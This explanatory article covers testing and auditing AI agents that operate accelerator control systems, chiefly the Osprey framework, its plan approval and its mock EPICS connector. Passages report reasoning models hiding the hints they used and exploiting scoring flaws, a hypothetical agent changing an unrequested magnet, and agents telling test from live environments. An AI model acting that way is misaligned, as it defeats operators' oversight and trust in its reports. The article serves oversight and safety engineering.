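# Auditable AI agents for control systems, from mock testing to live operation

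## Agents, control systems and test environments

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Scientific facilities have begun to connect such agents to working equipment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that help to run measurements and analyse data at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. The Advanced Light Source, a similar facility in California, had an agent in its control room by 2025. The people responsible for this equipment must be able to find out afterwards what an agent did and who approved it. They also need some reason to expect that an agent that behaved well in a simulation will behave well on the real equipment.

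### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it inside a program called the harness, which gives the model a user's request and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read the current of magnet Q7". The harness executes the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle of observing, reasoning, acting and updating memory that continues until a stopping condition is met. It notes that errors can build up from one round to the next and that some actions are irreversible.

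The model can affect the machine only through the harness and its tools, so engineers put limits, approval requests and logging there.

A reactive agent chooses each step only after seeing the result of the previous one. It can respond to surprises at once, but nobody can review the whole job beforehand because the later steps have not been chosen yet. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025), whose paper *Osprey* describes a framework for running agents in accelerator control rooms, add that reactive agents can lose track of the overall goal or call tools in a poor order, and that an early mistake can spread unchecked.

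A plan-first agent writes out all the steps before any of them runs. One published design, ReWOO, drafts the plan with blanks for the tool results and fills them in during execution. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, stresses that software can check such a plan against rules, and a supervisor can approve or reject it before any step runs. The drawback is that plans go stale. If the beam drifts between approval and execution, the operator has approved steps for a machine in a different state. Nowaczyk considers hybrids the most practical choice, with fast reactive layers for tight control and slower planning layers above them.

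### Channels, setpoints and readbacks

A control system is the hardware and software that read a machine's sensors and set its devices. (AI safety researchers also use "control" for the separate subject of containing an untrusted AI.) Many accelerators and telescopes use EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, an open-source set of components for remote control, alarms, feedback, data archiving and basic protection against unintended changes.

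Programs interact with an EPICS machine through channels, also called process variables. Summer-school slides from HZB (2024), a research centre in Berlin, define a process variable as "a named piece of data associated with the machine". A program sends the name out over the network, the server responsible for that name replies, and the program can then read the value, write to it or subscribe to changes. *Introduction to EPICS* (de Sá, 2025) explains that each channel also carries units, alarm limits and the time of its last update, so a program can tell a fresh reading from an old one.

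For the current in a magnet, the setpoint is the value somebody has requested, say 105 amperes, and the readback is the value an instrument measures, say 104.97. EPICS normally gives the two separate names, and a program can write to the setpoint but not to the readback. They can differ for ordinary reasons. Power supplies take time to ramp, measurements are noisy, and an interlock (a protective circuit that blocks operation under unsafe conditions) may have kept the supply switched off.

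*Controls Abstraction Towards Accelerator Physics* (King, Brynes et al., 2025) describes CATAP, a software package that lets staff set a tolerance between setpoint and readback, and a timeout after which an unfinished operation raises an error. An agent needs the same checks, because a successful write shows only that the control system accepted a number.

The size of these control systems makes mistakes easy. The Advanced Light Source exposes more than 230,000 channels, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025), and one incorrect magnet setting can cause extended downtime, beam loss or hardware damage while dozens of experiments are running.

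### The ladder of environments

Engineers therefore try an agent out in a series of environments, each closer to the real machine and more expensive to make mistakes in.

During development, developers work on their own computers, often with no control system behind the tools. This is the time to find misspelt arguments and broken connections. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), which concerns the servers that run the models, also recommends early checks, ordered from least to most resource-intensive.

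The next test environment is a mock, which answers the same requests as the real system without connecting to it. A simple mock stores whatever number the agent writes and returns it on the next read. It contains no physics, so changing a magnet setting has no effect on the beam readings.

A digital twin is a physics simulation of how a particular real machine responds. In *Controlling a digital twin of the CEBAF injector from EPICS*, Doredant and Ziemann (2026) built a small one for the first section of an accelerator at Jefferson Lab in Virginia. Programs that normally drive the hardware can drive the twin through EPICS channels. In their first test, they changed the angle of a steering magnet by 1 milliradian. A simple mock would have accepted the new angle without moving the beam, but the twin's beam moved by 0.36 millimetres at a position monitor 0.36 metres downstream, which is the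 correct displacement for that angle.

Specialists disagree about the term "digital twin". Roussel, Miskovich and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LUME to Support Virtual Accelerators and Digital Twins*, reserve it for a simulation that takes in live measurements and sends information back to the machine, and call an unconnected simulation a virtual accelerator. *Twinac* (2025) treats the two terms as synonyms. The looser sense is enough for testing an agent, because the simulated machine only needs to respond as the real one would.

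The next level above the twin is a dedicated test machine, which is real hardware where an error disrupts less than it would on the live system. CLARA, an electron accelerator at Daresbury Laboratory in England, is roughly this kind of facility, though it also hosts user experiments. The top level is production, the live system itself, where actions have real effects.

Nowaczyk also recommends read-only modes as intermediate steps between mock testing and live operation. An agent connected to the live machine without write permission gets real readings at little risk. However, this setup cannot show how the machine would respond to the agent's actions, which is usually the main uncertainty.

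*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) proposes a similar scale for manufacturing, with five levels of readiness: simulation only, digital twin, limited hardware trial, production, and certified safety-critical operation. To reach the digital-twin level, developers must report or estimate the gap between simulation and reality. Accelerator teams would benefit from adopting the same requirement.

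### Three requirements behind "behaves the same"

When engineers say that an agent behaves the same in testing and in production, they may mean any of three things.

- **Interface parity**: the agent's code and tools are the same in both places.
- **Environment fidelity**: the test environment's replies closely match those of the real system.
- **Behavioural consistency**: the agent acts alike in equivalent situations, across repeated runs and across environments.

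Each can fail while the other two hold. In an invented example, an operator asks an agent to raise the current in magnet Q7 from 100 to 105 amperes. The real power supply ramps at 1 ampere per second.

Interface parity can fail even when the simulated magnet is a faithful copy of the real one. Suppose the write tool used in testing takes the new value of the current, but the production version, written by another team with the same name and description, takes the amount to add. To raise the current from 100 to 105 amperes, the agent sends 105, as it did in every rehearsal, and so requests 205 amperes. A limit in the power supply might block the request.

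Now suppose the tools are identical but the mock lacks fidelity because it copies the setpoint to the readback instantly, whereas the real magnet takes time to ramp. In any environment, the agent checks the readback after one second and raises the setpoint by any shortfall. With a setpoint of 105 amperes, it reads 105 in the mock and stops. On the real magnet it reads 101 and raises the setpoint by 4 amperes to 109. The agent's behaviour is consistent, because it would have done the same in the mock if the readback had been 101, but the rehearsal never included a ramp.

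Finally, the agent may behave differently on the live machine even with identical tools and a twin that reproduces the ramp perfectly. In rehearsal, it might write 105, wait and confirm the readback. On the live machine, given the same request and readings, it might also raise the neighbouring magnet Q8, which nobody asked for. This is a failure of behavioural consistency, which a better connection or simulation would not have prevented.

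CLARA's virtual control system has strong interface parity but patchier fidelity. King and colleagues report that programs read and set values on it just as they do on the real control system, and that users switch between the two by changing a few settings on their computer. However, the virtual system leaves out noise on some devices by default, simulates the ramping of magnet currents only for some hardware, and allows writes to values that are read-only on the real machine. A script that mistakenly writes to a readback would therefore pass in the virtual system but fail on the real one.

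*Closing the Loop* (Brynes, King and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which the virtual channels are not linked to one another. On a real control system, setting a magnet's current may also update the channel for its magnetic strength. In this version it does not, although the design allows for adding such links.

Virtual testing is still useful. King and colleagues found it "relatively trivial" to deploy CATAP on the physical accelerator after testing it thoroughly on the virtual one. But CATAP is conventional software, so its success is evidence about parity and fidelity, and very little evidence about whether an agent would be consistent.

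CLARA's virtual channels also carry the prefix "VM-", which keeps them from clashing with the real names. An agent that sees the raw names can tell from the prefix which environment it is in, and could in principle act differently as a result.

### Auditability

An agent is auditable if someone else can later establish from records what it did, on what basis and with whose approval. The main record is the trace, an ordered log of the agent's inputs, plans, tool calls, replies and approvals. Du and colleagues recommend logging every tool call with its arguments and return value, in a searchable form. For actions on instruments, they also recommend logging the authenticated caller and any operator override. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a report from a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues also recommend recording the model version and the data involved.

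An agent's own account cannot replace these records. If its last message reads "Q7 is now at 105 amperes", the trace should show a readback of 105 after the write. Du and colleagues apply the same rule to permission, where an agent's memory of an earlier approval must not replace the authorisation record. They also warn that a request may have been executed even if no reply arrived, so the harness should check its status with the execution service before sending it again.

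Auditability is different from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its output. An auditor can locate the fault behind the 109-ampere episode in the mock without interpretability, because the trace shows a write of 105, a readback of 101 one second later and a second write of 109. The Q8 episode is harder. A good trace would establish that the agent changed Q8 without being asked, and what information it had at the time, but perhaps not why the model produced that call. Asking the model for its reasons may not help much, since Al-Refai and colleagues caution that after-the-fact explanations can merely rationalise an outcome.

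Even good logs produce accountability only if someone has access to them and the authority to act on them. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a supervisor may see only the final output, or that another company may hold the logs.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over unchanged

A conventional test feeds a program a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. Roussel and colleagues report that nightly tests at the LCLS X-ray laser in California use a virtual accelerator to check the software through which Badger, an optimisation program, interacts with the real machine. If a test that passed yesterday fails today, a programmer can reasonably suspect the code changes made in between.

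An agent can respond to the same request with different tool calls on different runs, partly because the model usually picks each next word partly at random. Some of these differences are harmless. For example, raising Q7 to 102.5 amperes and then to 105 is as good as raising it in one step, but a test that compares tool calls line by line would reject the two-step version. Testers therefore have to judge the machine's final state and whether the agent stayed within its limits on the way there.

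A single pass is also weaker evidence than it used to be. If an agent mishandles the magnet request in one run out of twenty, and the runs are independent, it will pass ten runs in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A tester would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Versions are also hard to compare, because a fall from nineteen successes in twenty to seventeen may be a real decline or just luck. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* requires tests of live agents to separate true regressions from normal run-to-run variation.

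The model can also change while the facility's own code stays the same. Some harnesses switch to a backup model when the preferred server is unreachable. Du and colleagues note that restoring a session's saved state does not guarantee that a different model will behave equivalently, and they want any such switch to be visible to the user or subject to approval.

Much of the system is still ordinary software, though. The tools, the limit checks and the connector (which translates an agent's standard read and write requests into one control system's protocol) should give the same output for the same input, and engineers can test them in the usual way. Du and colleagues would have this kind of software do as much as possible. They treat the agent as a "fallible operator" that selects from tested routines and supplies values within fixed bounds. Firmware or the control system enforces the physical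 limits regardless of the model's output.

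## How Osprey turns a request into a plan that can be checked

Osprey, the control-room framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, began in 2025 as a plan-first system. A language model planned the whole job, ordinary software checked the plan, and an operator could read it before anything ran. Osprey's *Part 3*, a tutorial in the framework's documentation, follows one request through these stages, using a mock control system in place of the accelerator. The user asks for a plot of the last 24 hours of beam current, a measure of how much charge is circulating in the machine.

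*Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Martino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers have since replaced this planner with a general-purpose coding agent. The original is still worth studying closely because its documentation shows which decisions a reviewer could see in advance and which came later.

### Extracting the task

In the tutorial, the user types "plot the beam current over the last 24" and leaves out the unit. Osprey uses a language model to turn the message into a task that makes sense on its own, and the model returns "Plot the beam current over the last 24 hours". The model also sets two flags, both false here, for whether the request relies on earlier messages and whether it relies on the user's saved notes.

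This stage has more to do in a long conversation. If the user asks "what was it an hour ago?", the model works out what "it" refers to and writes the quantity and the time into the task. Hellert and colleagues want the later stages to work from this short task statement because a full chat history would clutter the input and obscure the goal.

However, a mistake at this step affects everything after it. "Hours" was almost certainly the right guess, but a wrong guess would have led to a well-formed plan for the wrong task. Osprey's saved plan contains both the user's original words and the extracted task, so a reviewer can compare them.

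### Selecting capabilities

Osprey calls its tools capabilities. Each one combines the code for one kind of work with instructions and examples for the model. The tutorial's assistant has nine. Four deal with the control system: finding channels, reading them, writing to them, and retrieving past values from the archiver, a database of recorded readings. The other five interpret time expressions, run Python code, manage the user's notes, answer the user, and ask for clarification.

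A model decides separately for each capability whether the task needs it. Developers at the facility supply examples of tasks that do and don't need each capability. For the beam-current request, the model selects channel finding, time parsing, archiver retrieval and Python, but not current readings or notes. Osprey then gives the planner instructions for only the selected capabilities, which keeps the planner's input short even if the facility adds dozens of tools.

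A planner that has no instructions for writing to channels is unlikely to plan a write, but the selection does not enforce permissions. In the code printed in the documentation, the later check on the plan accepts any installed capability, including those that were not selected.

The tutorial's log is also incomplete, showing only six of the nine decisions described in the text. The capabilities for answering and clarifying appear in the final list without a logged decision, and channel writing does not appear at all. An auditor could not confirm from this log that the agent had ruled out writing, and would have to check the plan, which has no write step.

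### The five-step plan

The planner is a single call to a language model. In the tutorial, it took about five seconds and produced the five steps below. The last column shows what each step returned.

| Step | Capability | Needs results from | Success criterion in the plan | Result when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel finding | none | At least one valid beam-current address | One channel, DIAG:DCCT:MAIN:CURRENT:RB |
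| 2 | Time parsing | none | Start and end times for the last 24 hours | 10 November 15:25:16 to 11 November 15:25:16 |
| 3 | Archiver retrieval | Steps 1 and 2 | Timestamped values for all requested channels | 10,000 points for three channels |
| 4 | Python | Step 3 | An image file showing the trend | 82 lines of code, two figures |
| 5 | Respond | Step 4 | The user receives the plot and a confirmation | Plot and written summary |

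In planning mode, which makes Osprey wait for approval, it saves the plan as JSON, a text format that people and programs can both read. Each step has the same fields:

- `context_key` is the label under which Osprey will store the step's result, such as `beam_current_channels`.
- `capability` is the tool that will run.
- `task_objective` describes in a sentence what the step should accomplish.
- `success_criteria` describes, also in words, what would count as success.
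- `expected_output` gives the type of result, such as a list of channel addresses or a time range.
- `inputs` lists the labels of the earlier results that the step will use.
- `parameters` has room for extra settings and is empty in all five steps.

The labels connect the steps. The `inputs` field of step 3 contains `beam_current_channels` and `last_24_hours_timerange`, so the archiver request cannot start until both results exist. An auditor can follow the labels backward from a suspicious plot to the data, and from the data to the channel search. Steps 1 and 2 do not depend on each other, but Osprey still runs them one after the other.

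The labels also keep large datasets out of the model's text. One reading per second for a day produces 86,400 values, which would overload the model's input. Osprey stores the values and gives the model a description of how to access them, and the Python code then loads the full set. This removes one source of error, because the model doesn't have to copy thousands of numbers.

In the table, step 1 found one channel, but step 3 retrieved data for three. The tutorial probably combines output from more than one run, since its plan and results have different dates. In a real trace, an auditor would need to find out where the other two channels came from. Checking the plan's success criterion would not have revealed the discrepancy, because three channels also satisfy "at least one".

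The times are odd too. The final answer is stamped 07:25:24 on 11 November, almost eight hours before the end of the plotted period. One clock was probably set to universal time and the other to California time, but the log includes no time zones to confirm this. The mismatch is harmless here because the data are invented, but with a real archiver the same confusion could shift a plot by eight hours.

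### Checking the plan, pausing and resuming

Ordinary software checks the plan before any step runs. According to Osprey's *Orchestrator Planning*, the software confirms that every capability exists and that every input label refers to a real result or an earlier step. It also adds a final answer to the user if the model left one out. If the model invented a capability, Osprey rejects the plan and returns to the selection stage with a message explaining the error.

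These checks catch malformed plans, but not well-formed plans that don't suit the request. If the request is to plot the beam's current, a plan to plot its position would still pass, so the operator has to judge whether the plan is suitable.

In planning mode, Osprey shows the operator a numbered list of steps, with the objective and capability of each. The message also gives the location of the saved file, which contains the inputs and success criteria. Osprey then stores the state of the whole job using LangGraph, the software library it runs on, and waits for the operator, who can take as long as necessary because the job resumes from the stored state.

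After the operator approves a plan, the planning component runs again. It first checks the state for an approved plan and, if it finds one, uses it without calling the model. A second call could produce a different plan for the same request, so the plan that ran might not be the one the operator approved.

A short piece of code called the router then carries out the plan. It looks up the current step, starts the capability for that step and moves to the next step once it has the result. Osprey's *Orchestrator-First Architecture* describes this as execution "without runtime decisions". The model may still do a lot of work within a step, but it does not choose the next one.

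Hellert and colleagues also describe letting operators edit the plan or reject individual steps. At the tutorial's prompt, operators can only answer yes or no to the whole plan.

### The argument over planning ahead

Hellert and colleagues chose this design because they consider reactive agents brittle in long jobs. Such an agent can lose sight of the goal and make redundant calls, and it offers few natural points for a person to step in before a costly or irreversible action. An operator might approve a harmless-looking magnet change without knowing that it prepares for a much riskier one three steps later.

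The tutorial also gives a practical objection to reactive agents. They usually feed every tool's output back into the text the model reads, which fails when the output is thousands of archived readings. This problem comes from how those agents handle data and has little to do with choosing one step at a time. Osprey later gained a reactive mode that stores large results outside that text in the same way.

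The case for planning ahead is plausible, but Hellert and colleagues do not test it. Neither of the two demonstrations they offer in support compares a plan-first agent with a reactive one on the same tasks.

The main argument for reactive agents is that a plan made in advance cannot use results that do not yet exist. How much this matters depends on what is unknown. In the paper's other demonstration, a user asks which turbines on a wind farm have underperformed over two weeks and which need immediate maintenance. Osprey plans six steps: work out the dates, fetch turbine readings, fetch wind measurements, look up performance standards, calculate and rank the results, and write a report. The planner does not know the standards in advance, but it can still plan to pass them to the calculation, just as the beam-current plan passes on a channel address that nobody has looked up yet. The lookup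 later returns the rule that a turbine below 75 per cent needs maintenance.

It is therefore easy to plan around a missing value but not a missing step. If the readings from one turbine stopped halfway through the two weeks, a technician would check whether the sensor had failed before ranking the turbine last. The six-step plan contains no such check, and the router cannot add one. A reactive agent could add one if it noticed the gap, but it might miss the gap too.

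Osprey's first remedy for this problem is replanning. When a step fails, Osprey can retry it a limited number of times, make a new plan or select the capabilities again. *Orchestration*, the planner's reference page, describes approval for both first and replacement plans. However, Osprey replans only after an error. In the turbine example, the archive returns incomplete data without an error, so Osprey doesn't make a new plan. Replanning also cannot undo earlier steps. If the second step of a job has already changed a magnet, the new plan starts with the machine in a different state.

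Osprey's *Orchestration Architecture* also describes an optional reactive mode, which plans only one step at a time. If a capability fails, the model can try something else, skip the step or tell the user. The software still checks each step, gives the model up to two more attempts to correct an invalid one, and stops any job that exceeds a step limit (100 by default). The documentation recommends this mode for open-ended work, such as investigating a fault, and plan-first mode when predictability and auditability matter most.

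In reactive mode, the operator can approve each step before it runs, after seeing the results of earlier steps. Before approving a data retrieval, for example, the operator can see which channels the agent found. In plan-first mode, the operator approves the retrieval before anyone knows the channels, but can see the planned steps through to the end of the job. Using both kinds of approval would make sense for a job that depends on intermediate results and also changes the machine.

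Reactive mode also leaves a weaker record of the inputs. A plan-first step lists the exact labels of the results it will use, whereas the documented code for reactive mode takes the most recent result of the required type. If the agent has searched for beam-current channels and then for vacuum-pressure channels, the next archiver request gets the pressure channels, even if the plot was meant to show beam current. A complete trace would show which channels the request used, but the mistake would be harder to recognise because no earlier plan recorded the intended ones.

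### What an approval covers

An operator who approves the beam-current plan approves five sentences and their order. The channel address, exact times and code come later.

The Python step is the least specified in the plan. Its stated objective is harmless: a professional-looking plot of the beam current with labels and a legend. But the 82 lines of code that draw the plot are written only after the first three steps have finished, and a faulty script written for the same objective could also change a magnet setting.

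Osprey therefore checks the code separately. According to Osprey's *Python Execution*, a model generates the code, software scans it, an operator approves it if the settings require this, and then it runs. The scan looks for calls to Osprey's write function, which applies the facility's limits, and for direct calls to EPICS and other control software, which would bypass those limits. In the tutorial, the scan found no writes, so Osprey ran the script in read-only mode without asking for approval.

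The facility decides which code a person must approve. Osprey's *Human Approval* lists three settings, which require approval for no code, for all code, or only for code that writes to the control system. The last is the least disruptive, but whether a person checks the code then depends on the scan. A scan for known patterns can miss a write made in an unusual way, such as through a library it does not cover.

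Other barriers can stop a write that the scan misses. A facility can run Osprey in containers, which isolate programs from the rest of the computer. Code with no detected writes then goes to a container that does not allow writes. A master switch can also block all writes. The tutorial's script ran directly on the user's computer, not in a container.

When an operator approves a script, Osprey runs the stored version that the operator saw. But scripts often fail on the first attempt, and Osprey's *Python Service Overview* describes how the code generator uses the error messages to write a better version, which the operator has not read. Since the scan and the approval come after code generation in the documented order, the new version should go through both again. An auditor should expect a separate approval for every version that could write to the machine.

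Osprey can also write to channels without a Python script. In that case, a model works out the addresses and values from the task when the step runs. Osprey can then pause and show the operator each channel with its new value for approval. The operator learns much more from this second approval than from the first, because "adjust the steering magnets" has become a list of specific changes.

Osprey also has to interpret the operator's reply. According to its *Gateway Architecture*, Osprey first compares the reply with fixed lists. Words such as "yes", "yep" and "ok" approve the plan, while "no", "nah" and "cancel" reject it. Osprey sends any other wording to a language model, and if the model call fails, Osprey treats the plan as not approved. The tutorial gives a less careful account, in which the language model reads every reply.

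That default guards against a failed call, but not against a misclassified reply. Suppose the operator replies, "Fine, but leave out the second magnet." If the documented classifier labels this an approval, Osprey resumes the stored plan with the second magnet still in it. For hardware writes, it would be safer to accept only the words on the fixed lists and repeat the question after any other reply. The trace should also contain the operator's exact words, so that an auditor can check how the software classified them.

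All of this assumes that somebody reviewed the plan. Planning mode is off by default, so Osprey starts the first step as soon as the plan is ready. Users can turn the mode on for a single request, or the facility can turn it on for everyone. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, the paper on the Advanced Light Source, also describes operator approval of the plan as optional.

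The documentation's home page, by contrast, promises Osprey users "mandatory human oversight for safety-critical operations". The two statements are compatible if the mandatory part refers to actions on the machine. Hellert and colleagues report that every machine-control step at the Advanced Light Source needed explicit approval, whether or not anyone had reviewed the plan. But approval requirements are configurable, and the approval guide includes sample code that relaxes them for operators during the day. An auditor therefore needs both the plan and the settings in force at the time to know what an approval meant.

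### Plans and written reasoning as evidence

An Osprey plan is stronger evidence of what an agent did than the reasoning many language models write out before they answer or call a tool. That reasoning can look like a plan, but the model doesn't have to follow it. For example, a model can write that it will only read a magnet's current and then produce a call that changes the current. Osprey's router has to follow the plan, so if the plan has no archiver step, the router will not start one.

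Osprey enforces only part of the plan. The router enforces the order of the steps and the choice of capabilities, and the `inputs` field determines which stored results a step receives. The objective and the success criterion are sentences written by a model, and they deserve about as much trust as any other text from it. The objective guides the code that a model writes later but does not restrict it. The documented router does not test the success criterion before moving on.

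Suppose an agent changes a magnet's setting when nobody asked it to. In plan-first Osprey, the change must have come from a write step or from code inside another step, such as the Python step, so an auditor can search the plan and the saved scripts for it. Reasoning text might show why the model chose that magnet, which the plan may not, but only if the text reflects what influenced the model.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. A hint might be a remark that a professor favoured answer A, or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged this.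 Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

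These figures come from exam questions, where a model can follow a hint without working anything out in writing, so they do not show that three-quarters of all written reasoning is false. But in a long calculation or a ten-step repair, a model may need to write down intermediate results to succeed, and a reader can learn a good deal from them. Chen and colleagues concluded that monitoring the reasoning can help reveal bad behaviour, but that a clean record is not enough to rule it out.

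If a model can solve a hard problem without writing out its steps, a reader has even less to check. A facility should still save any reasoning text, because it may contain clues that the plan lacks. But the code, the record of tool calls, and the enforced parts of the plan are much more reliable evidence of what an agent did to a machine.

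## Osprey's mock control system and the switch to real hardware

The tutorial's beam-current request ran on a mock control system. To run the same assistant on a real accelerator, a developer replaces `type: mock` with `type: epics` in `config.yml`. The program code stays the same, according to Osprey's guide *Add a Connector*.

### How the switch works

The agent's tools call a general function such as `read_channel` with a channel name, and Osprey passes the request to the connector named in the `type` setting, so the tools do not contact EPICS directly. The Python scripts that the model writes use the same functions. Osprey's *Control System Connectors* lists nine operations that every connector must provide: connecting, disconnecting, reading one channel, reading several, writing, starting a subscription, ending one, fetching a channel's details, and checking that a channel exists. All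 connectors return readings in the same form, with a value, a time and details such as the unit.

This gives strong interface parity. Because one tool serves both systems, the earlier mix-up between a new value and an amount to add is unlikely. It could still happen, because Python checks only that a connector has the nine operations, not that they work correctly. A facility that doesn't use EPICS may have to write its own connector. Hellert and colleagues list LabVIEW and DOOCS among the control systems Osprey supports directly, but the guide describes only EPICS as built in.

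In practice, the switch takes more than changing one line. The facility also has to enter the addresses of its gateways, the computers that relay requests to the accelerator, and turn on writing, which is off by default. The archive of past readings has a separate `type` setting. If a developer changes the control system's `type` but forgets the archive's, the agent will compare readings from the real beam with made-up past readings.

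An auditor might not notice from the agent's stored results that the data came from the mock. The mock attaches the description "Mock channel" to each live reading, but the tutorial's code keeps only the value, time and unit. The mock archive does not label its data. A facility should therefore save the settings file with every run.

In Osprey's tutorial, saved scripts use the control-system settings that were in effect when the model generated them, so that someone can reproduce the run later. If an auditor reruns a notebook saved during live operation, it may therefore connect to the live machine, even if the assistant has switched back to the mock control system.

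### What the mock returns

The mock contains no list of channels and no model of an accelerator. When a program reads a channel for the first time, the mock searches the name for certain words and picks a starting value. These are the main rules in Osprey's code as of March 2026:

| Words in the channel name | Starting value |
|---|---|
| "current" and "beam" | 500 mA |
| "current" without "beam" | 150 A |
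| "voltage" | 5,000 V |
| "pressure" | 10⁻⁹ torr |
| "temp" | 25 °C |
| "position" or "pos" | 0 mm |
| none of the words it looks for | 100, with no unit |

The mock waits 10 milliseconds before replying, to imitate network delay, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the value. Developers can change both figures. Since the noise is proportional to the value, a position of 0 gets no noise, and every beam position monitor reads exactly zero.

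A write replaces the channel's stored value. If the channel name contains `:SP`, for setpoint, the mock replaces that text with `:RB`, for readback, and updates the channel with the resulting name, adding a random offset of about 0.1 per cent. It treats `:SET` and `:GET` as another such pair. Because this is a plain text replacement, it can miss the intended readback channel. Osprey's tutorial includes a sample script that writes to `MAGNET:SETPOINT`, for which the mock would update `MAGNET:GETPOINT`. A readback called `MAGNET:READBACK` would stay near 100 whatever the agent wrote.

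The mock also loses all writes when the program disconnects. *Control System Integration*, an older Osprey guide, recommends that each tool open a connection when it starts and close it when it finishes. If one step sets a magnet to 105 amperes this way and the next step opens a new connection to read it back, the reading will be about 150. A real magnet would still have a setpoint of 105. An agent could reasonably conclude from the mock's bad data that the write had failed. Keeping one connection open across both steps avoids the problem.

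### A drop in beam current that never happened

The archive has its own mock, which generates an artificial history for any channel over any period. For most channels, it combines a base value, a slow trend, a wave and random noise. For beam current, it imitates an accelerator that needs regular refills. The current decays by 5 per cent, a refill restores it, and the cycle repeats ten times.

The mock always generates ten refill cycles, however long the period, so refills are 2.4 hours apart in a 24-hour plot and 6 minutes apart in a one-hour plot. An agent that plots a day and then zooms in on one hour will therefore find a different history for that hour. The mock also returns at most 10,000 points per channel, which explains the round number in the tutorial.

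The mock even returns readings for times that are still in the future. In the tutorial, it filled the whole period with data despite the eight-hour clock mismatch. If the agent had sent those times to a real archive as local time, the last eight hours would have been empty, and somebody might have noticed the error.

The two mocks can also return inconsistent values for the same channel. In the tutorial, the agent found the channel `DIAG:DCCT:MAIN:CURRENT:RB`. A DCCT is an instrument that measures beam current, but the live mock has no rule for "dcct". Because the name contains "current" but not "beam", the live mock returns about 150 amperes, as it would for a magnet. The mock archive has a rule for "dcct" and generates values that average about 488.

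Suppose a user asks whether the beam current is normal compared with yesterday. The agent finds the right channel, reads 150, retrieves a day of values near 488, and reports that the beam has lost 69 per cent of its current. No such loss has occurred, yet the trace would show a correct plan, successful tool calls and correct arithmetic. The live reading is in amperes, but the archived values have no unit. If the agent assumed they were in milliamperes, a more sensible unit for beam current, it would find a 300-fold rise instead.

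The tutorial prints both rules together, so the mismatch does not come from comparing code from different dates. Adding "dcct" to the live mock's rule would fix this channel, but not others. For example, a channel with "energy" in its name reads about 1,900 live and averages about 110 in the archive. Generating live and archived values from one stored history would be safer.

The false alarm does little harm if a developer traces it to the mock. The greater risk is that the developer blames the agent and adds an instruction to ignore differences between live and archived values. The tests would then pass, and the agent might overlook a real loss of beam in production.

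The default noise can also be misleading because it mostly hides the 5 per cent decay in the beam current. The tutorial's version of the archive code adds 1 per cent noise to the current, but the default in Osprey's code as of May 2026 is 10 per cent, which gives a standard deviation of 50 around a value of 500.

### A magnet that does not exist

Suppose a model writing a script makes up the channel `SR:MAG:Q99:CURRENT:SP` at a facility with no magnet Q99. Osprey's channel finder picks names from the facility's own database, which guards against this, but a script can contain any text. The mock would treat Q99 like any other magnet. Osprey's EPICS connector would not:

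| Request | Mock | EPICS connector |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the channel exists | Yes | No, after 2 seconds |
| Read it | About 150 A | Connection error after 5 seconds |
| Read it together with two real channels | Three values | Two values and no error |
| Write 155, with writing turned on | Success | Failure |
| Check that the archive has its history | Yes | Yes |

Failures in a group read are the easiest to miss because the connector leaves out any channel it cannot read. A script meant to average readings from three magnets would average only two if one could not be read, and would report the result without a warning. Channels never fail on the mock, so testing there would not show whether the agent checks how many values it received.

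In the last row, the connector for the real EPICS archive assumes that every channel has a history, without looking the channel up. An agent that uses this check to test whether a channel name is real will therefore get the wrong answer for a made-up name, even in production.

After a connection error, a good agent would tell the operator that it could not find the channel. A worse one might try similar names until one worked, and read or change a different magnet as a result. The error message is the same whether the name is made up or the device is real but its server is switched off, so the agent can't tell which happened. Tests on Osprey's standard mock don't show whether an agent would report the error or try other names.

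A stricter mock would close much of this gap. Osprey accepts custom connectors, so a facility could write one that loads its real channel list and rejects every other name. A simulation that publishes EPICS channels rejects unknown names automatically, because no server replies to them. Brynes and colleagues generate both the virtual channels and the simulation model from a single description of the accelerator, which keeps the names consistent.

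### What the mock can test

The mock is a good test of data flow, even if its numbers are wrong. Developers can check that the channel address from step 1 reaches the archive request in step 3, that the agent reads the time range correctly, and that its plotting code can handle the archive's data format. They can also use the mock to check that Osprey asks for approval before a write and that a refusal stops the write.

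Mock testing works best for limits, because both connectors call the same checker before a write. A test with the facility's real limits file is therefore good evidence about production. For each channel, the checker can enforce a minimum, a maximum and a largest permitted step, or forbid writing altogether. It can also refuse any channel missing from the facility's database, which would stop a write to Q99 even on the mock. Testers should also make the checker fail, because if it stops with an unexpected error, both connectors log a warning and go ahead with the write.

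The mock and EPICS connectors handle write permissions differently. When writing is turned off, the mock connector refuses the request itself. As of March 2026, the EPICS connector's code has no such check, so another part of Osprey has to block the write. A refusal on the mock doesn't show that this other part works. An older setting, `enable_writes`, applies only to the mock and overrides the main write switch, so a facility that still has it in its settings could see writes succeed in testing with the main switch off.

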